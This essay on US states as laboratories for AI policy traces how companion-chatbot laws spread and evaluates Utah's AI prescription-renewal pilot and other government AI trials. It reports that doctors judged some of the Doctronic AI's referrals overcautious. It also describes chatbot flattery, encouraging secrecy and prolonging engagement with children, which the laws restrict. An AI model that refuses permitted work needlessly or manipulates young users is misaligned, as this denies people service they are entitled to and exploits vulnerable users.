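Researchers evaluating the school and welfare programmes could get most of their outcome data from records states already kept, such as test scores, benefit payments and earnings. But Medicaid's evaluators often had to run surveys or wait for states to provide data.

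Even the good evidence often missed the decision that it could have informed:

| Programme | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare waivers | August 1996: Congress limits benefits to five years | 2000–2002: final results from Florida and Connecticut |
| School Improvement Grants | December 2015: Congress drops the four required models | January 2017: final evaluation |
| i3 | December 2015: Congress creates a successor programme | June 2018: summary of the first 67 evaluations |
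| Medicaid in Arizona | September 2016: renewal for five years | October 2016: interim evaluation |
| Medicaid in Maryland | 2016: renewal | June 2023: due date of the final evaluation |

i3 avoided this problem in its own grants. A team whose strategy had worked could apply for the next and larger type of grant, and 38% of the successful Development and Validation grantees won one. The decision waited for the evidence because the rules of the competition made it wait. Otherwise Congress and the agencies acted on their own timetables, and evaluators could have kept up only with faster or interim results.

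These methods require many similar units under one authority. A state could use them to test an AI tutor by randomly choosing which of its schools use it, and a federal waiver scheme for AI could require such a test. The methods would not work for rules on AI development, because everyone uses the same model.

### What is left of the federal research arm

Just after Congress returned much of the authority over schools to the states, Gross and Hill (2016) argued in *The State Role in K–12 Education* that states were ready to experiment and learn from one another, possibly with the Education Department helping to collect and share the lessons. The department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, is the part best placed to do that. It commissioned the national evaluations of Race to the Top, School Improvement Grants and i3, oversees the What Works Clearinghouse and contains the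 federal centre for education statistics.

The Trump administration cut the institute heavily in early 2025. In February it cancelled 89 Education Department contracts worth nearly $900 million, most of them apparently the institute's, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). Mass layoffs followed in March. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the fullest account. It counts 108 cancelled contracts and says the department ended them without consulting the institute's acting director. The institute's staff fell from 192 in January 2025 to 22 a year later, and the statistics centre's fell from 104 to 12.

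The department had decided that the institute needed 20 people to meet its legal duties, but GAO found no analysis behind that number. The institute began hiring again in September 2025. It hired at least nine people, at least seven of whom it had laid off, and advertised at least 12 more jobs. It also reinstated some contracts because the work was critical or the law required it. In June 2026 the department's inspector general reported that the layoffs had hindered work that Congress requires (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*).

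Not everyone thinks this is a great loss. In *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs*, a blog post from September 2026, Tyler and Drew credit the institute with raising the quality of education research. But they recall that when a research society asked its members in early 2025 for federally funded studies that had made a real difference to schools, members could offer hardly any. The timing of the decisions on School Improvement Grants and i3 supports their complaint. Still, it is a better reason to change how the institute's findings reach decision-makers than to lose the staff who produce them. It also doesn't apply to the statistics centre, whose data researchers need to compare states.

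*A Vision and Strategy for Remaking the National Center for Education Statistics* (Martinez and Provasnik, 2026) lists helping states to collect standardised data, which can show whether reforms work, as one of the centre's three main jobs. The centre did much of this through voluntary projects with states, districts and researchers. *NCES Collaborative Relationships That Improve Data Quality* (Mulligan and Sharkey) reports that these projects ended or shrank sharply in early 2025. The systems these projects built still work, but nobody is using the projects to find and fix new problems, so the damage to the data may take years to appear.

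A shortage of experienced staff is slowing the Institute of Education Sciences' award of new grants, according to *FY26 Offers Hope for IES and the Science of Reading Hearing* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations. Money is not the immediate obstacle. Congress gave the institute about $790 million for the 2026 financial year, according to *Lawmakers maintain support for Institute of Education Sciences* (2026) from IHEP, a higher education policy group. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut the institute's funding, including the money for the national assessment. *Trump’s Proposed FY27 Budget Cuts Threaten the Future of Education Research*, from the advocacy group EdTrust, puts the assessment's proposed $137 million at 71% of its historical level.

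The administration also commissioned and, in February 2026, released a plan for rebuilding the institute. *A Year After Deep Cuts* (Mahnken, 2026) reported that a month later it was unclear whether officials would follow the plan. In September two people were filling five of the institute's six leadership posts, and GAO found that the institute still had neither a strategy nor a plan for the staff it needs.

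## Do states test new policies and copy the ones that work?

States copied the children's health insurance designs that worked best, but that case may not be typical. Since 2000, the best predictor of a state adopting a policy has been whether other states run by the same party have adopted it. The federal research arm is short of staff, so states now have more need to learn directly from one another. Companion chatbot laws, the best AI example so far, spread to states run by both parties in 2026, before anyone could know whether the first ones had protected any children.

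### Why a state might leave the experiment to others

Rose-Ackerman (1980) made the classic objection to the laboratory argument in *Risk Taking and Reelection*. A state that tries something new pays for the trial and takes the blame if it fails, while every other state can use the result for free. A politician who wants to be re-elected therefore has a reason to wait for other states to go first, which economists call free-riding.

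Suppose a trial of an AI tutor costs $10 million, and the result is worth $6 million to each of the 50 states. A state that pays for the trial alone loses $4 million, so no state runs one, even though the country would gain $290 million (50 × $6 million − $10 million). A federal grant of $5 million would leave the state that runs the trial $1 million better off. The national gain would still be $290 million, because the grant only moves half the cost to federal taxpayers.

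The grant may still not be enough. The state that runs the trial gains $1 million, but a state that waits for another to run it gains $6 million, so each may hold back and hope another applies. A $10 million grant would make the state that runs the trial as well off as those that wait. The grant would also need to require measurement, since an unmeasured trial is worth nothing to the other 49 states.

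*Laboratories of Democracy?* (Galle and Leahy, 2009), a law review article, continued the debate about innovation by decentralised governments. States pass new laws all the time, which is a difficulty for the free-riding argument. Plenty of states have been pioneers on AI, with more than 100 chatbot bills in 2026 alone.

The explanation may be that passing a law and evaluating it have separate costs and benefits. Suppose a chatbot law benefits its own state by $3 million more than it costs, while evaluating the law would cost another $10 million and be worth $6 million to each state. The legislature will pass the law and skip the evaluation. Free-riding then leaves the country with many laws and very little evaluation, which fits the AI laws passed to date better than a shortage of new policies does.

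DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020 and did not find that large and rich states went first more often. California was among the first adopters more often than any other state, but Florida and Texas ranked in the middle and small Connecticut ranked near the top. This suggests that the cost of going first is not the main obstacle, because large and rich states can spread that cost over more taxpayers.

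### Choosing a policy that the neighbours won't copy

Free-riding can also distort which policy a state chooses to try. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two states with different preferences. Each state picks a policy, decides whether to pay for a trial of it, and then adopts whichever of the two policies it prefers after seeing the results.

In an invented example, two states can each try a policy. A trial costs 3 and has an even chance of success. A successful policy is worth 10 to a state that likes it. If the states try different policies, each values the other's successful policy at only 6, because it suits that state less well. The table gives each state's average gain.

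| What the states do | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try the same policy | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| A tries a policy that B also likes, and B waits | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Each tries a different policy | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

The country does best when both states test the same policy, because there is then a 75% chance that at least one trial will succeed. But if A is going ahead, B gets 5 by waiting and only 4.5 by running its own trial, so B waits and A is left with 2. A can avoid this by deliberately choosing a policy that B likes less. Waiting then gives B a 50% chance of a policy worth 6 to it, or 3 on average, while running its own trial is worth 3.5. B therefore runs its own trial and A's gain rises from 2 to 3.5, but each state's result is less useful to the other.

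In Callander and Harstad's solution, a central government lets the states experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. States then compete to have their policy chosen, which gives them a reason to run trials and to pick something the others could accept. Congress could play this role on AI by announcing that it would base a national chatbot standard on the state laws with the best results. But it would have to wait for those results, because an earlier federal ban on state laws would end the competition before it produced anything. Callander and Harstad also count it as a real drawback that a uniform policy suits some states badly.

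*Laboratories of Democracy* presents a more favourable model, in which politicians care mainly about their reputations. Local politicians then try more varied policies than national ones would, but the country learns more as a result only if the places they govern are similar enough. Callander and Harstad find that some difference between states helps, because it makes waiting for another state to experiment less attractive. The two models therefore conflict on which states should experiment, and both depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

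Most legislatures writing chatbot laws built on what California and New York had done, contrary to the prediction that states avoid one another's policies. The model behind that prediction assumes that a state experiments to find out what works, but legislators who want to be seen protecting children have no reason to worry about who copies them.

### What states have copied in the past

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to others. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) gives three main reasons for it. States compete, for example by matching a neighbour's tax cut. They imitate, copying a state they admire or one whose leaders belong to the same party, whatever the results. They also learn, copying a policy because it worked elsewhere, and the argument that states serve as policy laboratories depends on this learning.

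The best-known evidence that states learn from each other comes from *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006), which studied changes to the Children's Health Insurance Program from 1998 to 2001. The programme covers children in low-income families. The study compared every pair of states each year to see whether one had changed its programme to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered more when the change cut costs, and when legislatures rather than agencies made it. Successful policies spread mainly between similar states.

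Conditions were unusually good for learning. Every state ran a version of the same federally funded programme, so officials could compare how many children each version covered and what it cost. Legislators comparing chatbot laws don't have figures like these.

DellaVigna and Kim covered far more policies, but could not observe how well most of them worked. For each policy, they scored, from −1 to 1, whether states similar to a given state had adopted it more often than chance would predict. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy, and we want to know whether geography makes Ohio likely to follow. If 5 of the 16 are among the 15 states closest to Ohio, the score is about 0, because chance would produce about that many. If 10 are, the score is almost 1.

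The table converts their estimates for the 2010s into a state's chance of adopting a policy in a given year. It starts from the average chance of 5% and raises one score at a time from 0 to 1.

| Which states have adopted the policy | Chance of adopting it this year |
|---|---|
| No pattern | 5% |
| States with a similar population and economy | 6% |
| Nearby states | 7% |
| States that vote similarly for president | 8% |
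| States under the same party's full control | 9% |

In the 1970s, similar voting had less than a third of the influence that distance had, and party control was not a reliable predictor until the 2000s. To check whether party control only reflected what voters wanted, DellaVigna and Kim adjusted for voters' opinions on policy and for migration between states. The estimated influence of presidential voting fell by nearly a third, but that of party control barely changed. They also found that since 1990, when one party has gained full control of a state's government, the state has become about 2 percentage points more likely to adopt policies that lean that party's way, and no more likely to adopt neutral ones. The same change had no such effect from 1950 to 1989.

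The expansion of Medicaid after 2010 shows how politics can keep states from adopting policies that fit their needs. The federal government paid the whole cost for newly eligible people through 2016 and at least 90% afterwards. States that voted Republican had more people who stood to benefit, yet they adopted the expansion later or not at all. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how quickly it joined.

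The studies of Volden and of DellaVigna and Kim can both be right. Volden's study period ended just as party was becoming important, and the programme he studied gave states something to compare. Among policies that economists had evaluated, DellaVigna and Kim found that both effective and ineffective ones have spread along party lines since 2000. A good result therefore does not free a policy from party politics, though it may still make a difference. States have also been adopting new policies faster since 2000, which leaves less time for the first results to arrive.

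### Who carries a policy from state to state

State legislators often have small staffs and short sessions, so outside groups write many of the bills. After Republicans won full control of Iowa's government in 2016, they passed a law on public-sector unions that drew heavily on a proposal by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. An allied network of think tanks published briefs supporting the law, and Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, pressed legislators to pledge publicly to vote for it.

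Some legal scholars conclude that such groups are the real laboratories, and that state officials are more like the subjects of the experiments. This is a serious objection to Brandeis's picture of states as laboratories, because a group that wants the same law everywhere will promote it wherever it has influence and doesn't need to wait to see how it worked in the first state.

I accept that who wrote a bill does not matter for evidence. Researchers even find a law easier to evaluate when several states pass the same lobbyist's text. Interest groups also bring ideas to legislatures that would never have had time to develop them. But someone still has to measure the results. The group has little reason to pay for an evaluation that might embarrass it, and the legislature has the free-riding problem described above.

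Legislators can also learn the wrong lessons from other states' experiments. *The Perils of Experimentation* (Livermore, 2017) distinguishes information about a policy's effects on the public from political information, such as which positions win votes and which campaign methods succeed. Legislators who copy a law because its sponsor was re-elected are relying on political information, which doesn't show whether the law worked.

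Many states study AI before they legislate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study it and that 18 of these had published reports. The reports gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks, and most of their discussion of risks was brief and general. Such committees can help a legislature understand the technology, but they cannot tell it what another state's law achieved until somebody has measured it.

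### How the companion chatbot laws spread

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, was a compromise. It required companies to monitor chats for signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to help, but only to take reasonable steps to protect children from sexual material, according to CalMatters (2025). The trade group TechNet opposed it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, withdrew its support because of what it called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to a newspaper story republished by ArcaMax.

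California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Twelve days later, a state Senate committee considered a bill to strengthen it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). No one could have learned much about the law's effects in that time.

Other states moved almost as quickly. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted laws by spring. Brennen's total of 14 by 1 July includes laws he describes as similar, and narrower counts are lower. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) named 11 states with broadly similar laws in June. Two of them are California and New York, so nine states had followed.

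The details of the laws suggest a lot of copying. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compared how often each of the same 11 states requires a chatbot to remind users that they are talking to a machine:

| Required reminder | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
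| Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

All 11 laws use a three-hour interval. Two or four hours would have been just as reasonable, and no state had results showing that three was best, so the shared number is evidence of copying. California and New York, which acted in 2025, are the most likely sources.

Idaho's chatbot law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's survey. WashU Law's table of state AI laws lists a Conversational AI Safety Act in Idaho and a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act in Nebraska, both taking effect on 1 July 2027. These similarities suggest a common template, though they don't show who drafted it. Neither state can have learned from the other's experience, because neither law is in force yet.

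### What legislators changed

States that borrowed from California also made considerable changes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) compares Oregon's and Washington's laws with California's SB 243. All three require companies to disclose that the chatbot is artificial and to have a plan for users who talk about harming themselves. But California's extra protections for minors apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. Oregon's also apply when the company has reason to believe so, and Washington's also cover chatbots aimed at children.

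Washington went furthest in regulating how chatbots behave. Its law restricts techniques that keep children talking, including excessive praise, imitating a romantic relationship and discouraging breaks. Oregon restricts rewards designed to prolong use. SB 243 does not address these techniques.

Brennen noted in July that Republican legislators put more emphasis on age checks and parental control. Georgia's law, for example, requires some chatbots to establish a user's age before giving access to sexual material and gives parents tools to manage a child's settings. The Democratic states then moved in the same direction. In September California passed SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October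 New York passed a second law that requires several methods of checking age, including at least one that does not depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

California legislators had already proposed parental tools and time limits while Georgia's bill was still waiting for its governor's signature. The two legislatures probably responded to the same worries, or listened to some of the same people, rather than California copying Georgia.

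Some of the pressure came from Common Sense Media, which in 2025 backed a stricter California bill, AB 1064. It would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging self-injury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he feared it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). New York's October law revives part of the idea by banning a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour with children, such as flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. The head of Common Sense Media called it the strongest AI safety bill for children in the country, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

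California tried a different approach after the veto. SB 1119 leaves chatbots available to minors but requires companies to assess the risks to children and undergo an independent audit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported it. Legislators seem to have learned what this governor would sign and what a large company would accept. In Livermore's terms, this is political information, which is useful for passing laws but does not show whether SB 243 had reduced self-harm.

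### Learning, imitation or shared concern?

States may also pass similar laws without copying each other, because they face the same problem at the same time. By 2026 the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, had led to national news coverage and lawsuits against chatbot companies. DellaVigna and Kim warn that learning, competition and shared preferences would all produce much the same spread of policies. The table shows where the three most likely explanations for the chatbot laws differ.

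| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | States wait for findings, keep what worked and drop what failed | Most states acted within six months of SB 243 taking effect, with no findings |
| Imitation | The same wording and numbers, including arbitrary ones | A three-hour interval in 11 laws, and near-twins in Idaho and Nebraska |
| Shared concern | States of both parties act at about the same time, some in their own way | Eight Republican and six Democratic states by July, after a scatter of earlier laws |

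The earlier laws are good evidence that states shared a concern about chatbots before there was a California text to copy. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counts ten chatbot laws in eight states from 2023 to 2025, and many have little in common. Maine required businesses to disclose that a customer was talking to a chatbot, Utah regulated mental-health chatbots, and New Hampshire made owners liable for chatbots that encourage children towards sex, drugs or self-harm.

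The mix of parties supports the same conclusion. DellaVigna and Kim simulated how a policy that began in California would spread. It spread through the West under the patterns of the 1990s, but under those of the 2010s it went mainly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and seldom to Utah or Arizona. A Californian idea that reaches Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa and Georgia within a year is therefore unusual, and party loyalty can't explain it. Child safety was also one of the few subjects that President Trump's order against state AI laws had marked as acceptable, so Republican legislators had less reason to avoid it.

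I think shared concern explains why so many states acted, and imitation explains why their laws look alike. States could not have learned from one another's results, because there were none. To test this explanation, researchers could use software to find recurring passages in all the chatbot bills, including the many that failed. That would show which states copied which, but not why. Researchers could also check whether states acted sooner after a nearby death or lawsuit, as we would expect if shared concern led them to act.

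No one can test whether states learn from these laws until results exist. California and Oregon require companies to report every year on their safety protocols, which is a start. Suppose a good study finds in 2028 that three-hour reminders make no difference but referrals to crisis lines help. Legislators will be learning if both parties' states then drop the reminders and keep the referrals, but not if every law keeps the reminders because they sound sensible, or if each party keeps its own package.

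A more immediate test will come when legislatures meet in 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that other states could use either California's new approach or New York's as a model. Neither law will have produced results by then, so if Democratic and Republican states choose different models, party will be the most likely reason.

### Are the states converging?

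The White House complains that the states are going in fifty different directions. Hayden replies that they have reached a consensus. Of the 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 that he examined, only 33, in 12 states, placed specific rules on the companies that develop or deploy AI. MultiState also sees a growing consensus in the chatbot laws, which it describes as the laboratory approach at work. But the Future of Privacy Forum sees "increasing divergence", and *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the same laws "a rapidly emerging patchwork". It describes Idaho's bill as unique, although Orrick found that the bill closely follows Nebraska's.

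Hayden's numbers undercut the claim that companies face more than a thousand state AI laws. They are weaker evidence that states agree, because even a few laws can conflict. He finds consensus on values such as transparency, safety and accountability, which are so broad that almost any two AI laws would share them. His figures also stop before the wave of chatbot laws in 2026.

I think state chatbot laws have converged on the main duties but differ in the details. Every law in MultiState's comparison requires reminders and a plan for users in crisis. The laws differ on which chatbots they cover, how hard a company must try to find out a user's age, and what counts as harm. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the crisis plan to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington extend it to eating disorders. These differences determine what a company has to build, so it may be fair to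 call the laws both a patchwork and a consensus.

The convergence may also be temporary. Oregon and Washington based their laws on California's SB 243, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. California has already passed a tougher law, so the other two states will begin enforcing versions of a law that California's legislators have decided was not enough.

The fact that many states adopt a policy doesn't show that it works, either. Forty-four states adopted new systems for evaluating teachers, with federal encouragement, and the national study found no average gain for pupils. The three-hour reminders adopted by 11 states could also be ineffective.

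The laws will still be easier to evaluate because they are similar and start at different times. California's began in January 2026, Oregon's and Washington's begin in January 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's begin in July 2027, while most states have no such law. This is close to the staggered pattern that made the national study of teacher evaluation possible.

Spillover could spoil the comparison, however. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that unclear and overlapping rules could push companies to apply the strictest version in every state. If children in Ohio also got Washington's hourly reminder, comparing the two states would not show whether it worked.

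## What have states learned by deploying AI themselves?

States that deploy AI have learned how to supervise it and what goes wrong first, but very little about whether it leaves people better off. State trials ought to work best for government's own uses of AI, because the effects mostly stay inside one state and the state can control who gets the tool. Officials have seldom used that control to create a comparison group.

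### AI tools in schools

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Pilot Program Act* (2025) is a model bill for state legislatures from ExcelinEd, an education policy group founded by former Florida governor Jeb Bush. It would pay school districts to use AI tutoring and teaching platforms from a state-approved list. Each district's application would name its chosen platform, the pupils who would use it and measurable goals. At the end of the pilot, the district would report pupils' results and what went well or badly. The state education department would judge the platforms using data on results, survey teachers and school leaders, and publish its findings.

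This is much more than Wisconsin required for its early warning system, where nobody systematically recorded what schools did. But the bill does not require a comparison group, and some of its other terms would make one hard to find later. The department scores applications, so the best-prepared districts would probably win, as states that were already reforming did in Race to the Top. The platforms must supply the data on pupils' progress, and they have no data on pupils who don't use them. The bill lists subscriptions, training and technical support among the costs the grant may cover, but not evaluation.

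If pupils in a pilot gain 12 points on the platform's own mathematics test over a year, and similar pupils without the platform would have gained 11, the platform added only one point. A state following the bill could truthfully report the 12-point gain without learning this. The department could measure the platform's effect by choosing pilot districts by lottery from those that qualify and comparing them with the districts not chosen on state tests, which nearly every pupil takes.

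In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024), some human tutors were randomly given an AI assistant that suggested how to respond when a pupil was stuck. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and the gain was 9 points among pupils of lower-rated tutors. The trial measured mastery with short quizzes at the end of lessons, so it doesn't show that state test scores would rise. It also tested an aid for tutors, which may work differently from an AI that teaches alone. A state could still use the same design to test either kind of tool.

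### How a Utah sandbox agreement works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's sandbox through agreements with individual companies. Each agreement adjusts how an existing rule applies to a specific AI product, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The best-known agreement, from January 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Each renewal can last 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

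A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a term of 12 months and lets either side end it at any time. Doctronic must report every month on how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. Patients keep their right to sue. Doctors check less as the trial goes on:

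| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A sample of 5–10% each month |

The phases are a sensible way to limit harm and would catch common mistakes quickly, but they are much less likely to catch rare ones. If the AI made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals, and each patient made one request, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no such error among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of seeing none among all 1,250.

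Utah can lift only its own rules. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

### What the first five months showed

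Utah published results after five months, which is fast compared with the school reforms. This table uses percentages from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and assumes that the doctors' views on referred cases apply to all cases.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Out of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
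| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought this overcautious | 9 |

The AI and the doctor agreed on about 85% of requests, and most of their disagreements were about excessive caution. The six cases in the second row matter most for safety, because in later phases the AI would issue renewals like these before any doctor reviewed them. A second doctor examined the six cases and usually sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as sound if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91% to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

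That second review covered just the renewals the first doctor had questioned, so the rate could only go up. A fairer check would also have sent some approved renewals to a second doctor, who would presumably have questioned a few. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since begun an independent review. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a patient's kidney disease, the reviewer might miss it too. Nobody has published how often two ordinary doctors agree about a refill, so readers can't tell whether 91% is good.

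The early evidence on harm was reassuring but limited. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements the company had analysed carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

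None of this shows that patients benefited. When the pilot began, state officials said they would track on-time refills, whether patients kept taking their medicine, safety, and cost, and would publish the results for other states (Medical Economics, 2026). The office then left most measures of benefit until later phases, and seven months into the 12-month agreement, the pilot was still in its first phase.

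Even with those measures, the office will have trouble interpreting them. It acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the people who choose the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways, and it expects the pilot's monitoring to address this. For example, people who sign up to renew their pills online may already be more determined to take them. Monitoring these users more closely won't help, because it can't show how they would have done without the AI.

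Utah would need a comparison group, though a modest one might be enough. If 70% of patients normally refill on time and the AI raises this to 75%, a trial with about 1,250 randomly assigned patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first two phases have exactly that number of patients. Pharmacies already record everyone's refills, so the state would not need to collect much new data on the comparison group.

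### What Utah changed

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. State officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal, and they invited the board to review the data (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

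Two weeks later the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and requiring questions about bleeding before the AI renewed certain drugs that prevent blood clots. Patients on one blood-pressure drug would need a recent blood test. The office also told Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The clause was hard to reconcile with the agreement, which preserved patients' right to sue.

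The office also considered requiring the AI to see a patient's full medical record. A strict rule would have excluded many of the people the pilot was meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Officials instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and ask patients who declined both for their reasons. Officials accepted some extra risk partly to keep collecting evidence, so the lack of a comparison group is harder to justify.

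These lessons are useful, and other states could copy the revised drug list right away. But little of this came from patient data. Doctors and pharmacists raised the concerns about particular drugs after looking at the list, and the office found the liability clause by reading Doctronic's terms of service. Both could have happened before the launch.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, credited Utah's prescription renewal pilot with meaningful safeguards in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she also criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) objected to the sandbox approach itself and called for common standards for licensing medical AI, like those that doctors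 must meet. If two states tested AI against the same standard, researchers could also compare the results.

### Utah's later pilots, and Texas

Utah's second agreement on prescriptions, with a company called Legion, covers only psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Unlike Doctronic's, it sets a numerical standard that the AI must meet. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 97%, itself a generous count, would have missed both thresholds, though its much longer drug list makes agreement harder to reach.

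A pass mark set in advance stops a state from deciding afterwards that whatever happened was good enough, but an AI that falls short can still pass by chance. One with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the 98% test on 250 requests about one time in eight. The company also has a strong reason to want reviewers who tend to agree with its AI, so it matters who employs them.

Phase 2 of Doctronic's pilot shows why the terms need to stay fixed. The agreement requires doctors to review renewals for all of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the company would sample 10% of cases. If the state accepts that, doctors will check about 100 renewals instead of 1,000.

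In October 2026 Utah expanded the programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. The new work includes acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, also agreed to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). Some of the pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

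Utah therefore expanded its experiment before it had measured any benefit from the first pilot, much as federal officials renewed Medicaid waivers before the evaluations arrived. This time it brought in outside evaluators, which addresses part of Mello's criticism. Who pays the evaluators will matter less than whether they compare patients in the pilots with similar people outside them.

Texas opened a sandbox in January 2026. Companies can test an AI system in it for up to 36 months, three times the length of the Doctronic agreement, and must report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and users' feedback. The extra time would let a state follow patients with a chronic illness or observe enough rare errors to count them, but the product is also more likely to have changed completely before the final report. Neither state's scheme requires a comparison group, so a longer test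 in Texas would mostly produce more of the same kind of data.

*Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, a law-firm note on JD Supra, suggests that sandboxes like Utah's may satisfy the federal task force that challenges burdensome state AI laws. If so, states may find it politically easier to run trials than to write rules.

### AI assistants for state employees

Office trials have mostly relied on asking employees whether the tool helped. Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies, who estimated that it saved them 95 minutes on each day they used it, or about a fifth of a working day (*Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT*, 2025). The figure shows that employees liked the tool and would probably keep using it, but it depends on their guesses about how long the work would have taken without ChatGPT, which people are bad at judging.

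A 2025 randomised trial by the research organisation METR shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Sixteen experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at estimating the time they save.

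From August to early October 2024, Utah held a "bake off" to see whether chatbots could support staff at the State Tax Commission. NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, presents it as a way for other states to choose between suppliers. A state can use such a contest to decide which chatbot to buy, but to learn whether it needs one, it must also include staff working without a chatbot.

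By October 2025 most Utah state employees had Google's Gemini assistant, and the commerce department was using AI to process licences for nurses and other professionals trained abroad, according to Axios' *How Utah is using AI for government services* (2025). A general assistant is hard to evaluate once nearly everyone has it. The licence work would be much easier to evaluate, because the department presumably knows when it received and decided each application. Officials could compare the change in waiting times with the change for licences that staff still process by hand, and count how often they later had to correct a decision.

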